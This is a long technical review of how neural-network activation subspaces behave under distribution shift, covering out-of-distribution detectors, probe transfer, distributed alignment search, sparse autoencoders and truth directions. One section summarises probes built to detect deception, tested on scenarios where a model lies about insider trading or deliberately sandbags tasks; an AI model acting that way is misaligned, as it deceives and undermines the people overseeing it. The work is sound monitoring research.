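Because 100 is a large fraction of 256, some small angles would appear by chance. The last column shows what to expect from chance alone, calculated from the limiting distribution for random subspaces.

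The agreement is surprising because the training activations varied only with the state of the game and the test activations only with its appearance. Yet an unfamiliar background moved activations along the same directions as changes in the game's state. This may be partly because the first network ends in a linear layer, which can stretch some directions far more than others regardless of the image.

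Most of the shift was inside an even smaller subspace, the first ten training PCs:

| What changed | Share of mean shift in ten PCs | Share of variance shift in ten PCs |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 87.5% | nearly 100% |
| Decoy characters | 96.1% | 99.1% |
| Agent's appearance | 85.2% | 99.4% |

The mean shift was concentrated in the ten leading PCs, whereas ten random directions would contain about 4% of it. But those PCs also contain about 88% of the training variance, so the shift was hardly more concentrated in them than the difference between two ordinary training frames would be.

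The variance column exaggerates the concentration because the measure squares each component's change in variance before summing. If the first PC's variance changes by 10 and the variances of 100 minor components change by 0.5 each, the first PC accounts for 80% of the sum of squares but only 17% of the total change.

Even if appearance had no effect on the activations, holding the game state fixed would give the test set less variance than the training set and an average that reflects one state instead of many. Both differences would lie mostly along the leading training PCs, so the platform game can't show how much of the measured shift came from appearance.

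Existing benchmarks that weren't built around a frozen state provide better evidence. In two control tasks with real video backgrounds, the first ten principal components contained 94% to 98% of the mean shift and nearly all of the variance shift. The angles between the subspaces were at most 3° for the best-aligned pair of directions and 11° to 31° for the 31st pair. Zelezetsky and colleagues found the same general pattern in five games from the Procgen benchmark.

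Zelezetsky and colleagues measured how far activations moved within the subspace by comparing the training and test distributions along each of the first ten PCs. The average distance, weighted toward PCs with more variance, was about 0.6 training standard deviations. Changes in the mean accounted for 67% of this distance, changes in variance for 7%, and changes in the distributions' shape for most of the rest. A systematic shift of this size can matter for a policy trained on only one background, but principal angles don't measure it.

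### Where the alignment weakens

Zelezetsky and colleagues repeated the analysis with DINOv2, a general-purpose vision transformer that they didn't train on the tasks. On a robotic door-opening task with video backgrounds, its first ten PCs contained about 82% of the training variance and 99% of the variance shift. The smallest angle between the training and test subspaces was about 6°, and the 31st smallest was about 18°.

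In the two control tasks, DINOv2's activations stayed mostly within the leading directions under mild changes to the background. As the changes became more severe, more of the variation appeared outside the first ten principal components. This happened less in the network trained on the task, perhaps because a general-purpose network represents details of the video that aren't needed to balance a pole.

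Inverting the colours of every image, or changing the background, decoys and agent all at once, also reduced the alignment in the platform game. Activations therefore don't always stay in the old subspace when the scenery changes. How well they stay there depends on how severe the change is and how the network was trained.

### The warning sign in low-variance directions

Researchers who try to flag inputs unlike the training data, a task called *out-of-distribution detection*, often look outside the leading subspace. In *Perturbations in the Orthogonal Complement Subspace for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Huang, Deng and colleagues (2025) describe familiar images as varying mostly within the leading subspace and unfamiliar ones as spreading further into its orthogonal complement.

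Quint (2026), in *Perturb and Correct*, compared the two kinds of direction in a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The detector was the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an activation is from the average of the nearest class, after dividing the movement along each direction by its usual spread. If $v_i$ is a direction, $\lambda_i$ the variance of familiar images along it and μ the class average, then

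$$D^2(x) = \sum_i \frac{\big(v_i^\top(x-\mu)\big)^2}{\lambda_i}$$

The detector had to separate ImageNet photographs from two collections of similar-looking images that belong to none of its categories.

| Directions used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 96 with the highest variance | 0.683 |
| All 768 | 0.788 |
| 96 with the lowest variance | 0.818 |

Both subspaces have 96 dimensions, so the gap between 0.683 and 0.818 comes from which directions they contain. The lowest-variance eighth of the space did better than the whole space, which suggests that the other directions added more noise than information.

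*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) describes two other detectors that use the complement in simpler ways. ViM gives the classifier an extra, imaginary class whose score is the length of the activation's component outside the principal subspace. NeCo divides the length of the component inside the subspace by the activation's total length. The squared lengths of the two components add up to the squared length of the activation, so a low NeCo score means that a large share of the activation is outside the subspace.

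In a benchmark of many detectors, measuring what lies outside the subspace was not always the best way to detect inputs from a new distribution. In fine-tuned vision transformers, the leading detectors mostly measured what a subspace fails to reconstruct. In convolutional networks, detectors based on the margin between classes did best when the new images resembled the training images. Keeping only the top principal components generally improved detection in these networks, probably because many detectors don't divide deviations by the usual spread in each direction, so deviations in low-variance directions are too small to help.

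The ranking of detectors also correlated with how tightly each network clusters the activations of a class around their average (r between 0.37 and 0.70, depending on the training method), so the best place to look for a shift depends partly on the network.

### Why both patterns can occur

The two lines of research measure movement in different units. Zelezetsky and colleagues ask where most of the squared distance lies, whereas a Mahalanobis detector asks where the movement is large compared with ordinary variation. The same shift can give opposite answers. Suppose new inputs move activations by 5 along a direction with a standard deviation of 10, and by 0.5 along one with a standard deviation of 0.1:

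| Direction | Movement | Share of squared distance | Movement in standard deviations | AUROC for detecting new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High variance | 5 | 99% | 0.5 | 0.54 |
| Low variance | 0.5 | 1% | 5 | above 0.99 |

The values in the last column assume normal distributions, with each input scored by its squared distance from the old average. Almost all the movement is along the high-variance direction, but a detector that uses only that direction does little better than guessing.

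The platform game showed traces of both patterns. Along some of the last PCs, the share of variance rose from about one part in a million in training to about one in ten thousand in the test. Zelezetsky and colleagues set these components aside because they contributed negligibly to the total shift. That is reasonable if the aim is to explain most of the shift, but a detector that divides by the training variance would weight these components heavily. For the very last components, where the training variance was almost zero, such ratios may reflect little more than rounding error.

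Quint made 20 copies of the vision transformer, randomly changed some weights in each, and adjusted the next layer so that the copies still gave nearly the same predictions on familiar images. In another sign that high-variance directions dominate a network's behaviour, the changes moved activations more along high-variance directions than low-variance ones. The 96 highest-variance directions accounted for 26.7% of the squared movement and the 96 lowest for 4.7%, whereas an even spread would give 12.5% each. The uncertainty of the copies' averaged prediction detected unfamiliar images with an AUROC of 0.765, which was worse than the Mahalanobis distance. One reason may be that the copies give similar predictions for an image that is unusual only in its position along low-variance directions, so averaging them adds little uncertainty.

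### What this means for keeping only the top PCs

If most of the shift is inside the top PCs, projecting onto them removes very little of it. In the platform game, the first ten PCs contained between 85.2% and 96.1% of the squared mean shift, so projection would shorten the shift by only 2% to 8%. Dropping those PCs would remove most of the shift, but could also remove information the policy uses. In the Procgen game Heist, pushing the activation along the first PC by 0.9 standard deviations changed the policy's action distribution about 4 to 12 times as much as in the other four games, measured by KL divergence. This suggests that the direction carries information about the task as well as the effects of appearance.

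Without changing the subspace, Zelezetsky and colleagues trained the policy to tolerate movement within it by adding random noise along the leading PCs, in proportion to the spread along each. In the platform game, this raised the agent's peak average score by up to 20% when the appearance changed. The advantage was smaller in the tests with inverted colours and combined changes, where more of the variation fell outside the training subspace.

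Adding equal noise in all 256 directions made the agent worse. This doesn't show that the leading PCs are special, because the comparison changed both the directions and the amount of noise in each. In directions where activations barely vary, equal noise is much larger than the ordinary variation. A fairer control would add noise along a few random directions, scaled to the usual spread along each.

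Restricting a probe to the top PCs helps against the part of the shift that falls outside them, because the probe has no weights there to cause errors. But its output then can't be used to detect that part of the shift. To detect it while keeping the restricted probe, one can separately monitor the norm of the representation's component outside the subspace.

### Contexts and domains in language models

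The closest evidence for language models comes from comparing subspaces across prompts and tasks, with less attention to where activations move within them. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six Llama and Qwen models on a reverse-dictionary task. Each prompt listed examples of descriptions paired with words, then a new description for the model to name. The researchers then changed the examples and checked whether activations for the new descriptions still lay in the same subspace.

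The subspace for each set of examples consisted of coordinates that the middle and late layers shared and that were more consistent across layers than in shuffled data. These subspaces overlapped more as the number of examples rose from 1 to 24, but little more after that. Similarities between concepts inside the subspaces also became more consistent from one set of examples to another. Larger models, such as Llama-3.1-70B, showed more agreement between contexts than smaller ones.

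These subspaces are much bigger than the ones in earlier experiments, so some overlap is expected by chance:

| Model | Dimensions in full space | Dimensions in shared subspace | Overlap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8,192 | 1,180 | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5,120 | 1,221 | 24% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 1,250 | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3,584 | 1,292 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2,048 | 1,537 | 75% |

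Overlap here is the average squared cosine of the principal angles. Chance overlap is lowest in the largest model, so it can't explain why that model's subspaces overlap more.

Agreement between contexts in Llama-3.1-70B fell sharply when Xu and colleagues increased the subspace to 2,048 dimensions. They suggest that the extra directions depend more on context. But the task has only 1,854 concepts, whose centred activations can span at most 1,853 dimensions. The data therefore could not determine at least 195 of the directions, so some loss of agreement was inevitable.

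The subspace affects the model's answers. Xu and colleagues corrupted the example descriptions, then restored only the part of the activation inside the subspace to its value under the correct prompt. In Llama-3.1-70B, this recovered up to 91% of the lost performance, measured by the log-probability of the right word, and up to 98% when they corrupted the final description instead. Random subspaces of equal size recovered much less, so the effect depends on which directions are restored. Deleting everything outside the subspace left performance almost unchanged at most layers, but not at the last few.

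They also tested whether relationships between concepts carry over from one context to another. They took the difference between the activations for two concepts under one set of examples and added it to an activation under another set. This pushed the model towards the intended word almost as effectively as a difference taken from the same context. But they first rotated the difference with a transformation fitted to other concepts in both contexts. A step like this is necessary because each fit produces its own axes, so the experiment doesn't show whether a direction from one context would work unchanged in another.

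The shift in this experiment was also mild. The examples changed, but the task and the concepts the model had to name came from the same collection. The overlap is evidence that a model can reuse a subspace when the surrounding prompt changes, but we can infer little from it about a new kind of task.

Diego-Simón and colleagues found little overlap between the subspaces for different kinds of task. They trained separate probes on Llama's activations for spatial layouts, family trees, metro maps, the order of variables, and social interactions such as who helps whom. Each probe maps activations into a subspace where the distance between two entities indicates whether they are related and the direction between them indicates how. The directions for different domains were largely perpendicular, but those for spatial layouts clearly overlapped with those for the order of variables. This may be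 because both domains involve placing things along an axis.

The probes used up to 512 dimensions, but the overlap score includes only one direction for each type of relation, such as "left of" or "greater than". Two sets of a few directions in a 4,096-dimensional space would be nearly perpendicular by chance, so the result doesn't show whether the rest of the subspaces overlap. It is also unclear how much of the separation comes from the model and how much from fitting the probes. A probe with this many weights can often solve its task in several ways, so even two probes trained on different halves of the same domain might not match perfectly. Their overlap would be a useful baseline.

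Within one domain, the probes worked fairly well on new wording, such as "rightward of" in place of "to the right of". Replacing all the entity names with unfamiliar ones lowered the scores considerably more, but they stayed well above a random baseline.

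## Do probes restricted to a few directions transfer better to new data?

A probe restricted to a few directions can transfer much better than a probe on the full activation, but only with the right directions. Random directions have done worse than the full activation, and the top principal components (PCs) are unreliable. The clearest successes so far either relied on labels from the new data to choose the directions or appeared in one model but not in another.

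### Detecting deception in unfamiliar scenarios

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B's activations in role-play scenarios that gave the model a chance to lie. After they dropped ambiguous responses, 172 deceptive and 59 honest ones remained. They tested the probes on three other datasets. In two, the model plays a trader who has used inside information and must either report the trade or answer a direct question about it. In the third, called Sandbagging, the model has instructions to deliberately underperform on some tasks.

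The probe's input was the layer-15 activation, averaged over the tokens of the response. Using all the dimensions, the probe already reached an AUROC of 0.874 on the direct question, which left little room for improvement. The two harder datasets are more informative:

| Training data | Directions | Trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | All 4,096 dimensions | 0.706 | 0.606 |
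| Role-play | 19 PCs chosen by their descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Role-play | About 15 PCs chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| The target dataset itself | First 100 PCs | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The last row shows that the first 100 PCs of the role-play activations contain enough information to detect deception in both datasets. The role-play probe does badly because it learns the wrong direction within them.

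Yoo and Skapars used a greedy search to find better directions. Starting with no components, they tried adding each of the 100 PCs in turn, trained a probe on the role-play data each time, and kept the PC that most improved AUROC on the target dataset. They repeated this until no addition raised AUROC by more than 0.001. They chose the PCs using four fifths of the target data and tested on the held-out fifth. On average, the search kept 15 PCs for the trading report, 8 for the direct question and 14 for Sandbagging.

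The probe's weights come entirely from role-play data, but the choice of PCs depends on target labels. The result therefore shows that a transferable subspace exists, but not that it could have been found without those labels. Someone who had them could train a probe directly on the target data and score slightly higher.

It also doesn't show that the chosen PCs have much to do with deception in general. Training on role-play gives every PC a positive or negative weight. Even if these signs were unrelated to the new task, about half of them would be right by chance, and a search with target labels could pick the useful PCs from that half. Repeating the search after shuffling the role-play labels would show how much of the gain arises this way, but the paper doesn't report this test.

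The chosen PCs show little sign of a single deception subspace that works for all three datasets. When Yoo and Skapars ran the search on each full target dataset, it chose 13, 7 and 15 PCs, and five PCs appeared on two lists. Random lists of the same lengths would have about four such overlaps.

Simpler ways of choosing the PCs failed on at least one of the hard datasets. Using the same number of highest-variance PCs matched the greedy search on the direct question but did much worse on the other two. The PCs with the largest weights in the role-play probe transferred about as well as the full activation. Ranking PCs by their weights in a probe trained on the target worked well on the trading report but scored below chance on Sandbagging. The latter result suggests that role-play training gave some of these PCs weights of the wrong sign, so a direction can separate the classes in both datasets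 and still hurt transfer.

Choosing the 19 PCs in the second row of the table required no target data. For each of the 100 PCs, a language model read the eight training examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest, described the contrast, and rated from 1 to 10 how useful it would be for detecting deception elsewhere. No PC scored above 6, and Yoo and Skapars kept the ones that scored 6 in two separate runs. Restricting the probe to these PCs closed 78% of the gap between the full activation and the greedy search on the trading report, but only 25% on Sandbagging.

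The chosen PCs beat both the top 19 by variance and the remaining 81. There is no comparison with 19 random PCs from the same hundred, so it is unclear how much the descriptions helped beyond excluding most of the leading PCs. The ratings agreed only partly with the search. PC 62, which contrasts denial with giving details, was rated 6, and the search chose it for two datasets. The search also chose PC 9 for two datasets, but that component, which contrasts talk of medical leave with talk of project status, was rated 3.

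### Do fewer directions help by themselves?

Keeping only the leading principal components (PCs) often changes a probe's performance very little. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026), probes that point from one class average to the other had nearly the same AUROC on the first 64 PCs as on the full activation. The remaining PCs had too little variance to matter much to these probes.

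Restricting a probe to a few directions can also remove the information it needs. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) trained probes to recognise which of ten languages a word came from. In the middle layers of the Qwen3 models, SmolLM3 and the larger BLOOM models, a probe on the principal components that held 98% of the variance was about 9% accurate, which is no better than guessing. A probe on the remaining components was at least 99% accurate. This didn't happen in OPT or XGLM, so the effect of choosing a subspace by variance can depend on the model family.

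Using labels to choose the directions can make probes much more accurate. *Beyond Language* (2026) averaged the activations for each concept and took the ten leading PCs of those averages. Probes in this subspace identified the concept 8 to 20 percentage points more accurately than probes in the full space. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy rose from about 54% to 72%. A five-dimensional subspace built from the averages for each *format* captured the input's format but almost nothing about the concept. Both subspaces are tiny, so size can't explain the difference between them. But part of the gain over the full space may come from having fewer weights to overfit.

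### Learning a subspace by swapping its contents

Labels for the property of interest aren't the only guide to the right directions. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) looks for the directions that control the model's answer. It works as follows:

1. Take two inputs, a base and a source, for which the model gives different answers, for example No and Yes.
2. Run the model on both inputs and stop at a chosen layer. Replace the base activation's projection onto a k-dimensional subspace with the source's projection, leaving the rest of the base activation alone.
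3. Run the remaining layers on the result. If the subspace controls the answer, the base should now produce the source's answer.
4. Adjust the subspace to make this happen more often, and repeat with many pairs. The model's own weights stay fixed.

Dasgupta and colleagues used the same swap to test a subspace they had found another way, whereas DAS trains the subspace on the swap's outcome. The *interchange intervention accuracy*, which we call control accuracy here, is the share of swaps on new pairs that produce the intended answer.

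A few dimensions are often enough. *The Confidence Manifold* used DAS to localise the model's judgment of whether an answer is correct to at most five dimensions. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) studied prompts where the right value depends on which context is being asked about, such as a painting or the scene around it. In Qwen2.5-3B, swapping one learned direction switched the answer 88% of the time, and swapping four switched it every time. Swapping one random direction switched it 58% of the time, so only the improvement over that baseline can be attributed to the learned subspace.

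A direction that controls a model's answers on new examples of one task can still fail when the possible answers change. In *Test, then Route* (2026), swapping a single learned direction always switched a model's answer between "dog" and "cat" on new examples. When the possible answers were "fox" and "owl", the same swap worked at most 1.3% of the time in every model. In Gemma-3-4B, the dog–cat direction carried over almost perfectly to Tamil and Chinese. Its perfect score on the original task was not enough to tell which of these changes it would withstand.

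### Predicting when a model will be wrong

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether subspaces found this way help predict a model's mistakes on unfamiliar inputs. They reasoned that features the model uses should remain informative when irrelevant features of the prompt change.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct performed five tasks: picking out the name that isn't repeated in a sentence, checking whether a price falls within a range, naming the country of a city, answering multiple-choice questions, and obeying an instruction not to recognise Harry Potter. The prompts for each task were changed in two ways that kept the correct answer the same, such as adding typos, translating names or rephrasing the template. The test set contained equal numbers of examples the model got right and wrong, and a predictor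 fitted only on the original prompts had to tell them apart.

They proposed two predictors based on the DAS subspace. *Counterfactual simulation* copies the test input's projection into several base inputs that the model answers correctly, and checks whether the answers change as they should. In the simplest case, where the base should adopt the test input's own answer, the score with B bases is

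$$\text{score}(s) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} p_{b \leftarrow s}(\text{answer to } s)$$

where $p_{b\leftarrow s}$ is the model's output probability for base b after the swap. A low score suggests that the test input's projection doesn't clearly encode the answer.

*Value probing* avoids the extra runs. It trains a classifier inside the subspace to predict which value the model has computed (such as Yes or No) and uses the classifier's confidence as the score. An activation near the boundary between two values gets a low score.

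Counterfactual simulation was the best predictor on eight of the ten shifts. These are the AUROCs on six of them:

| Change to the prompt | Counterfactual simulation | Value probing | Probe on the last token | Model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names: Chinese names | 0.997 | 0.611 | 0.607 | 0.767 |
| Prices: new currency | 0.856 | 0.777 | 0.627 | 0.631 |
| Cities: new language | 0.939 | 0.691 | 0.808 | 0.874 |
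| Cities: new examples | 0.931 | 0.652 | 0.858 | 0.693 |
| Multiple choice: distracting option | 0.810 | 0.774 | 0.694 | 0.770 |
| Harry Potter: rephrased | 0.772 | 0.649 | 0.648 | 0.739 |

The confidence column uses the probabilities of the first few output tokens.

Counterfactual simulation reruns the model's later layers for every base, so it isn't really a probe. Value probing is the better test of whether a readout from a small subspace transfers, and its results are much weaker than those of counterfactual simulation. Its AUROC averaged 0.745 over all ten shifts, compared with 0.714 for the last-token probe and 0.723 for the model's confidence. It did worse than the last-token probe on both shifts in the city task.

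A third method, an ordinary correctness probe trained where the causal variable is located (for example, at the last token of the city's name), did better than value probing, with an average of 0.781. Some of the benefit of finding the mechanism therefore comes from knowing which token and layer to read. In the multiple-choice and Harry Potter tasks, where that location is the last token, this probe scored almost the same as the last-token probe, which suggests that it read the whole activation there and not just the subspace.

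The subspaces also varied in size, from four dimensions or fewer in some tasks to 256 in the name task. Huang and colleagues didn't compare them with random subspaces of the same size, so their results can't separate the effect of using few directions from the effect of choosing the right ones.

### Six directions for judging code

A later study, *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026), includes that control. Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b each wrote several solutions to each programming problem. Each model then answered Yes or No when asked whether each of its own solutions was correct. These answers were unreliable, with accuracies between 57% and 74% when correct and incorrect programs were weighted equally.

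At several layers, they used DAS to find six directions that controlled the model's verdict on a program. They trained a value probe on those directions and compared it with a probe on the full activation and with the model's confidence in its verdict. They used each method to predict, separately, whether the verdict was right and whether the program was right. These answers can differ, for example when a model correctly rejects a broken program.

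They tested transfer between Python, C++ and Java, and between two benchmarks, LiveCodeBench (algorithmic puzzles) and BigCodeBench (practical tasks that use software libraries). The table gives AUROCs averaged over three splits of the problems, and the language rows are also averaged over all pairs of languages.

| What changes | Qwen: six directions | Qwen: full activation | Qwen: confidence | gpt-oss: six directions | gpt-oss: full activation | gpt-oss: confidence |
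|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Is the verdict right?* | | | | | | |
| Nothing | 0.758 | 0.761 | 0.644 | 0.713 | 0.774 | 0.542 |
| Language | 0.728 | 0.668 | 0.643 | 0.646 | 0.668 | 0.536 |
| LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench | 0.485 | 0.480 | 0.552 | 0.599 | 0.478 | 0.598 |
| BigCodeBench to LiveCodeBench | 0.695 | 0.516 | 0.669 | 0.605 | 0.476 | 0.544 |
| *Is the program right?* | | | | | | |
| Language | 0.810 | 0.790 | 0.755 | 0.666 | 0.693 | 0.691 |
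| LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench | 0.642 | 0.656 | 0.650 | 0.638 | 0.575 | 0.648 |
| BigCodeBench to LiveCodeBench | 0.815 | 0.697 | 0.815 | 0.712 | 0.690 | 0.721 |

In Qwen3-Coder, the full-activation probe's AUROC fell by 0.093 when the language changed, while the six-direction probe's fell by 0.031. The six-direction probe also beat the best non-causal method for each pair of languages by an average of 0.042 (95% interval ±0.021). Counterfactual simulation had the same average AUROC as the six-direction probe, 0.728, so its extra runs did not improve the average here.

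Campos and colleagues tested whether any six directions would work by training the same value probe on three random six-dimensional subspaces at the same layer. These probes scored 0.48 to 0.61 on new languages, compared with 0.70 to 0.75 for the learned subspace. Using few dimensions therefore did not improve transfer by itself. The random subspaces did worse than the full activation, presumably because they lost most of the signal. This is the clearest evidence that transfer depends on choosing the right directions.

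The comparison with the full-activation probe is less controlled, because the two probes differ in more than their number of dimensions. The full-activation probe was trained to separate right verdicts from wrong ones. The value probe was trained to separate Yes from No on programs the model had judged correctly, and its score was the distance of its output probability from one half. A clear Yes and a clear No therefore both get high scores, which no linear probe can achieve along a single axis. The study doesn't include a full-activation probe trained and scored the same way as the value probe, so it can't show how much of the gain comes from the subspace.

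For program correctness, the two recipes are nearly the same, since both probes are trained directly on whether programs pass their tests. In this comparison, the six-direction probe's AUROC on new languages was only 0.020 higher than the other probe's in Qwen3-Coder, and it was 0.027 lower in gpt-oss. Rerunning a single configuration on another machine can change its AUROC by up to 0.02, although averages over many runs should vary less.

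The advantage on verdicts also did not extend to gpt-oss or to the move from LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench. After that move, both of Qwen3-Coder's probes scored slightly below chance, and the model's own confidence did better. In the move from BigCodeBench to LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-Coder's value probe scored 0.695, against 0.516 for the full activation, but confidence was nearly as good at 0.669. In gpt-oss, six directions beat the full activation by about 0.12 or 0.13 in both moves, but reached only about 0.6.

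Even the successful probe was mostly detecting difficult problems. A probe can get a high AUROC over all solutions by giving low scores to everything written for a hard problem. When Campos and colleagues compared only solutions to the same problem, all the trained methods for Qwen3-Coder scored between 0.616 and 0.618 on verdicts in a new language, and using six directions no longer gave an advantage.

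For program correctness, a probe that read Qwen3-Coder's activation at the end of the problem statement, before the model had written any code, reached 0.891 without a distribution shift, compared with 0.886 for a probe that read the activation after the model had processed the program. Such probes could help decide which problems need more testing, but they are poor at choosing among several solutions to one problem.

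### Why control over the answer doesn't guarantee prediction

DAS finds directions that determine the model's answer, but these directions may carry no information about whether the answer is right. Suppose one coordinate is +1 when the model is about to output Yes and −1 when it is about to output No. Swapping these values switches every answer, so the control accuracy is 100%. But the coordinate's distance from zero is the same for right and wrong answers, so a value probe that uses it has an AUROC of 0.5.

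If the coordinate is instead close to zero when the evidence is weak and far from zero when it is strong, its size can help predict errors. There is no particular reason to expect DAS to find this second kind of coordinate. Huang and colleagues and Campos and colleagues trained it only on inputs that the model had answered correctly, so the training did not select for directions that separate right answers from wrong ones.

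In gpt-oss, probes tended to transfer worse at the layers where the learned subspace gave more control over the verdict. At layers 17 to 21, swapping the subspace produced the intended verdict 91% to 95% of the time, but value probes in it scored only 0.52 to 0.58 on new languages, no better than in random subspaces. At layers 11 and 13, the swap worked 54% to 64% of the time, and the probes scored 0.56 to 0.68. One possible explanation is that the later layers contain only the answer, while the earlier ones still contain a graded judgment. If so, the same doesn't happen at the layers tested in Qwen3-Coder, where subspaces in which the swap worked 95% of the time were still informative.

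Huang and colleagues found a positive correlation between a subspace's control accuracy and how well it predicted errors, but the correlation no longer held once control accuracy approached 100%. Some early-layer subspaces had strong control but predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes those early variables correctly even when its final answer is wrong. For example, a variable such as "the second name is the repeated one" can be essential to the answer even if the model's errors come from other steps.

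### Sparse features under distribution shift

Another way to choose a few directions is to train a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), which converts each activation into a much longer list of features, most of them zero for any given input. Each feature is meant to represent one concept, and a probe can use only the features relevant to its task. A feature's value depends on the activation's component along one direction, and is zero when that component is below a threshold. A probe on 16 features therefore uses at most 16 directions of the original activation.

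Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared SAE probes with standard ones on 113 classification tasks, mainly in Gemma-2-9B. Eight of the tasks also had test data with a distribution shift, such as prompts translated into another language or cartoon characters in place of historical figures. On average, logistic regression on the full activation generalised better to this shifted data than the SAE probe did.

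They also trained probes on up to 100 of the top principal components, but only in tests without a distribution shift, so the eight shifted datasets don't show whether PCA helps under shift. In the standard setting, logistic regression on all dimensions was most often the best method.

A well-chosen feature can still fail on new data. One SAE feature responded to mentions of living rooms and detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUROC of 0.99. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the prompts into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64, because the feature represented the English expression rather than the concept and didn't respond to the French phrase at all.

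One attempt to improve transfer used a language model to rank eight features by their descriptions, then dropped the least relevant. This raised AUROC by 0.024 on the living-room task and 0.052 on another, both much less than the loss from the shift, and it didn't help on a third. The feature that transferred best to French, with an AUROC of 0.648, had a description about laboratory equipment and had been ranked last. This is another reason to be cautious about choosing PCs by their descriptions.

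Other comparisons of SAE features have had mixed results. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, tested whether SAE features that indicate a question is answerable work across different kinds of question. Probes on the full activation did better than the SAE features within each kind, and the features transferred inconsistently to other kinds. In image models, *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports that classifiers on SAE features beat classifiers on the original activations when the images came from a new distribution. The SAEs were trained on ImageNet before the classifiers were, which may have made the categories easier to learn.

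*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that both kinds of probe have trouble with new combinations of familiar concepts when a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions. A small example shows the problem for a linear probe. Suppose three concepts share a plane, with their directions 120° apart, so that the activation for two concepts is the sum of their directions:

| Concepts present | Activation | Role |
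|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | Training, positive |
| 2 and 3 | (−1, 0) | Training, negative |
| 1 and 3 | (0.5, −0.87) | New combination, positive |

A probe for concept 1 that points from the negative training example to the positive one, with its cut-off halfway between them, classifies both correctly. But the new combination falls exactly on the cut-off, so the probe can't classify it. Projecting onto a smaller subspace can make this worse, because the same concepts then share even fewer dimensions.

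Goodfire, an interpretability company, has argued that the earlier evaluations may have underestimated SAEs because they used clean data with little distribution shift. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) used a larger shift, training probes to detect malicious prompts on 17 of 18 datasets and testing them on the one left out, for each dataset in turn. Probes on the full activation still did better than probes on SAE features.

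In Llama-3.1-8B, probes on the full activations had an AUROC of 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets and 0.912 when the test dataset was new. Probes on SAE features had an AUROC of 0.838 on new datasets. The SAE features came from layer 27 and the full activations from layer 31, but the difference in layers is unlikely to explain the gap, because a full-activation probe did about as well at layer 27 as at layer 31.

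The datasets made it easy to learn shortcuts, since six contained only malicious prompts and five only benign ones. A probe that recognised the source of such a prompt automatically knew its label. To find features that worked this way, Fomin compared each feature's weight in the full probe, $w_j$, with its weight after leaving out dataset i:

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

A value near 1 means the feature keeps its weight whichever dataset is left out, while a value near zero or below means a single dataset was responsible for most of the weight, or for its sign. By this measure, 28% to 44% of the most important SAE features were shortcuts, depending on the model.

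Fomin also tried projecting out the directions that identify the datasets, but this didn't close the performance gap between familiar and new datasets. Those directions partly overlap with the directions that separate malicious prompts from benign ones, so removing them also removes some of the signal used to detect malicious prompts.

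## How stable are the directions that represent truth?

A direction that separates true statements from false ones often works on new topics, but it can completely reverse the ranking of negated statements, placing false ones above true ones. Whether this happens depends on the layer and the model, and two directions are enough to explain it. Experiments on superficial changes, such as typos or a switch from textbook prose to clinical notes, seem to contradict each other, mostly because they measure different things.

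### Why one direction failed

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained small neural networks to classify simple statements as true or false from a language model's activations. The networks also worked on topics missing from their training data. Others got similar results with linear probes, which suggested that models have a *truth direction*, a single direction that runs from false statements to true ones whatever the subject.

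Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested this idea on negations. They trained the same kind of network on three late layers of LLaMA-30B, which has 60 layers, using statements about animals, cities, companies and other subjects. They then tested it on scientific facts, and on the same kind of facts with a "not" inserted:

| Layer | Facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, with some negations in training |
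|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |
| 56 | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| 60 | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |

Guessing would give about 50%, so an accuracy of 37% means the networks tended to label true negated facts as false and false ones as true. For the last column, the training data also included the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies, which brought accuracy only slightly above chance. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the networks had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not elsewhere.

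The LessWrong post *How well do truth probes generalise* discusses the possibility that a probe detects *close association* rather than truth. "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated, so a probe that detects association will correctly classify "Beijing is in China" as true, but it will also classify "Beijing is not in China" as true. Such a probe can classify every affirmative statement correctly and still misclassify every negated one.

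### Two directions instead of one

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, proposed a geometric explanation. They worked mainly with the chat version of Llama-3-8B, reading the activation at each statement's final full stop in layer 12. Their statements covered six topics, each in an affirmative and a negated version. They approximated each activation as

$$a = \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

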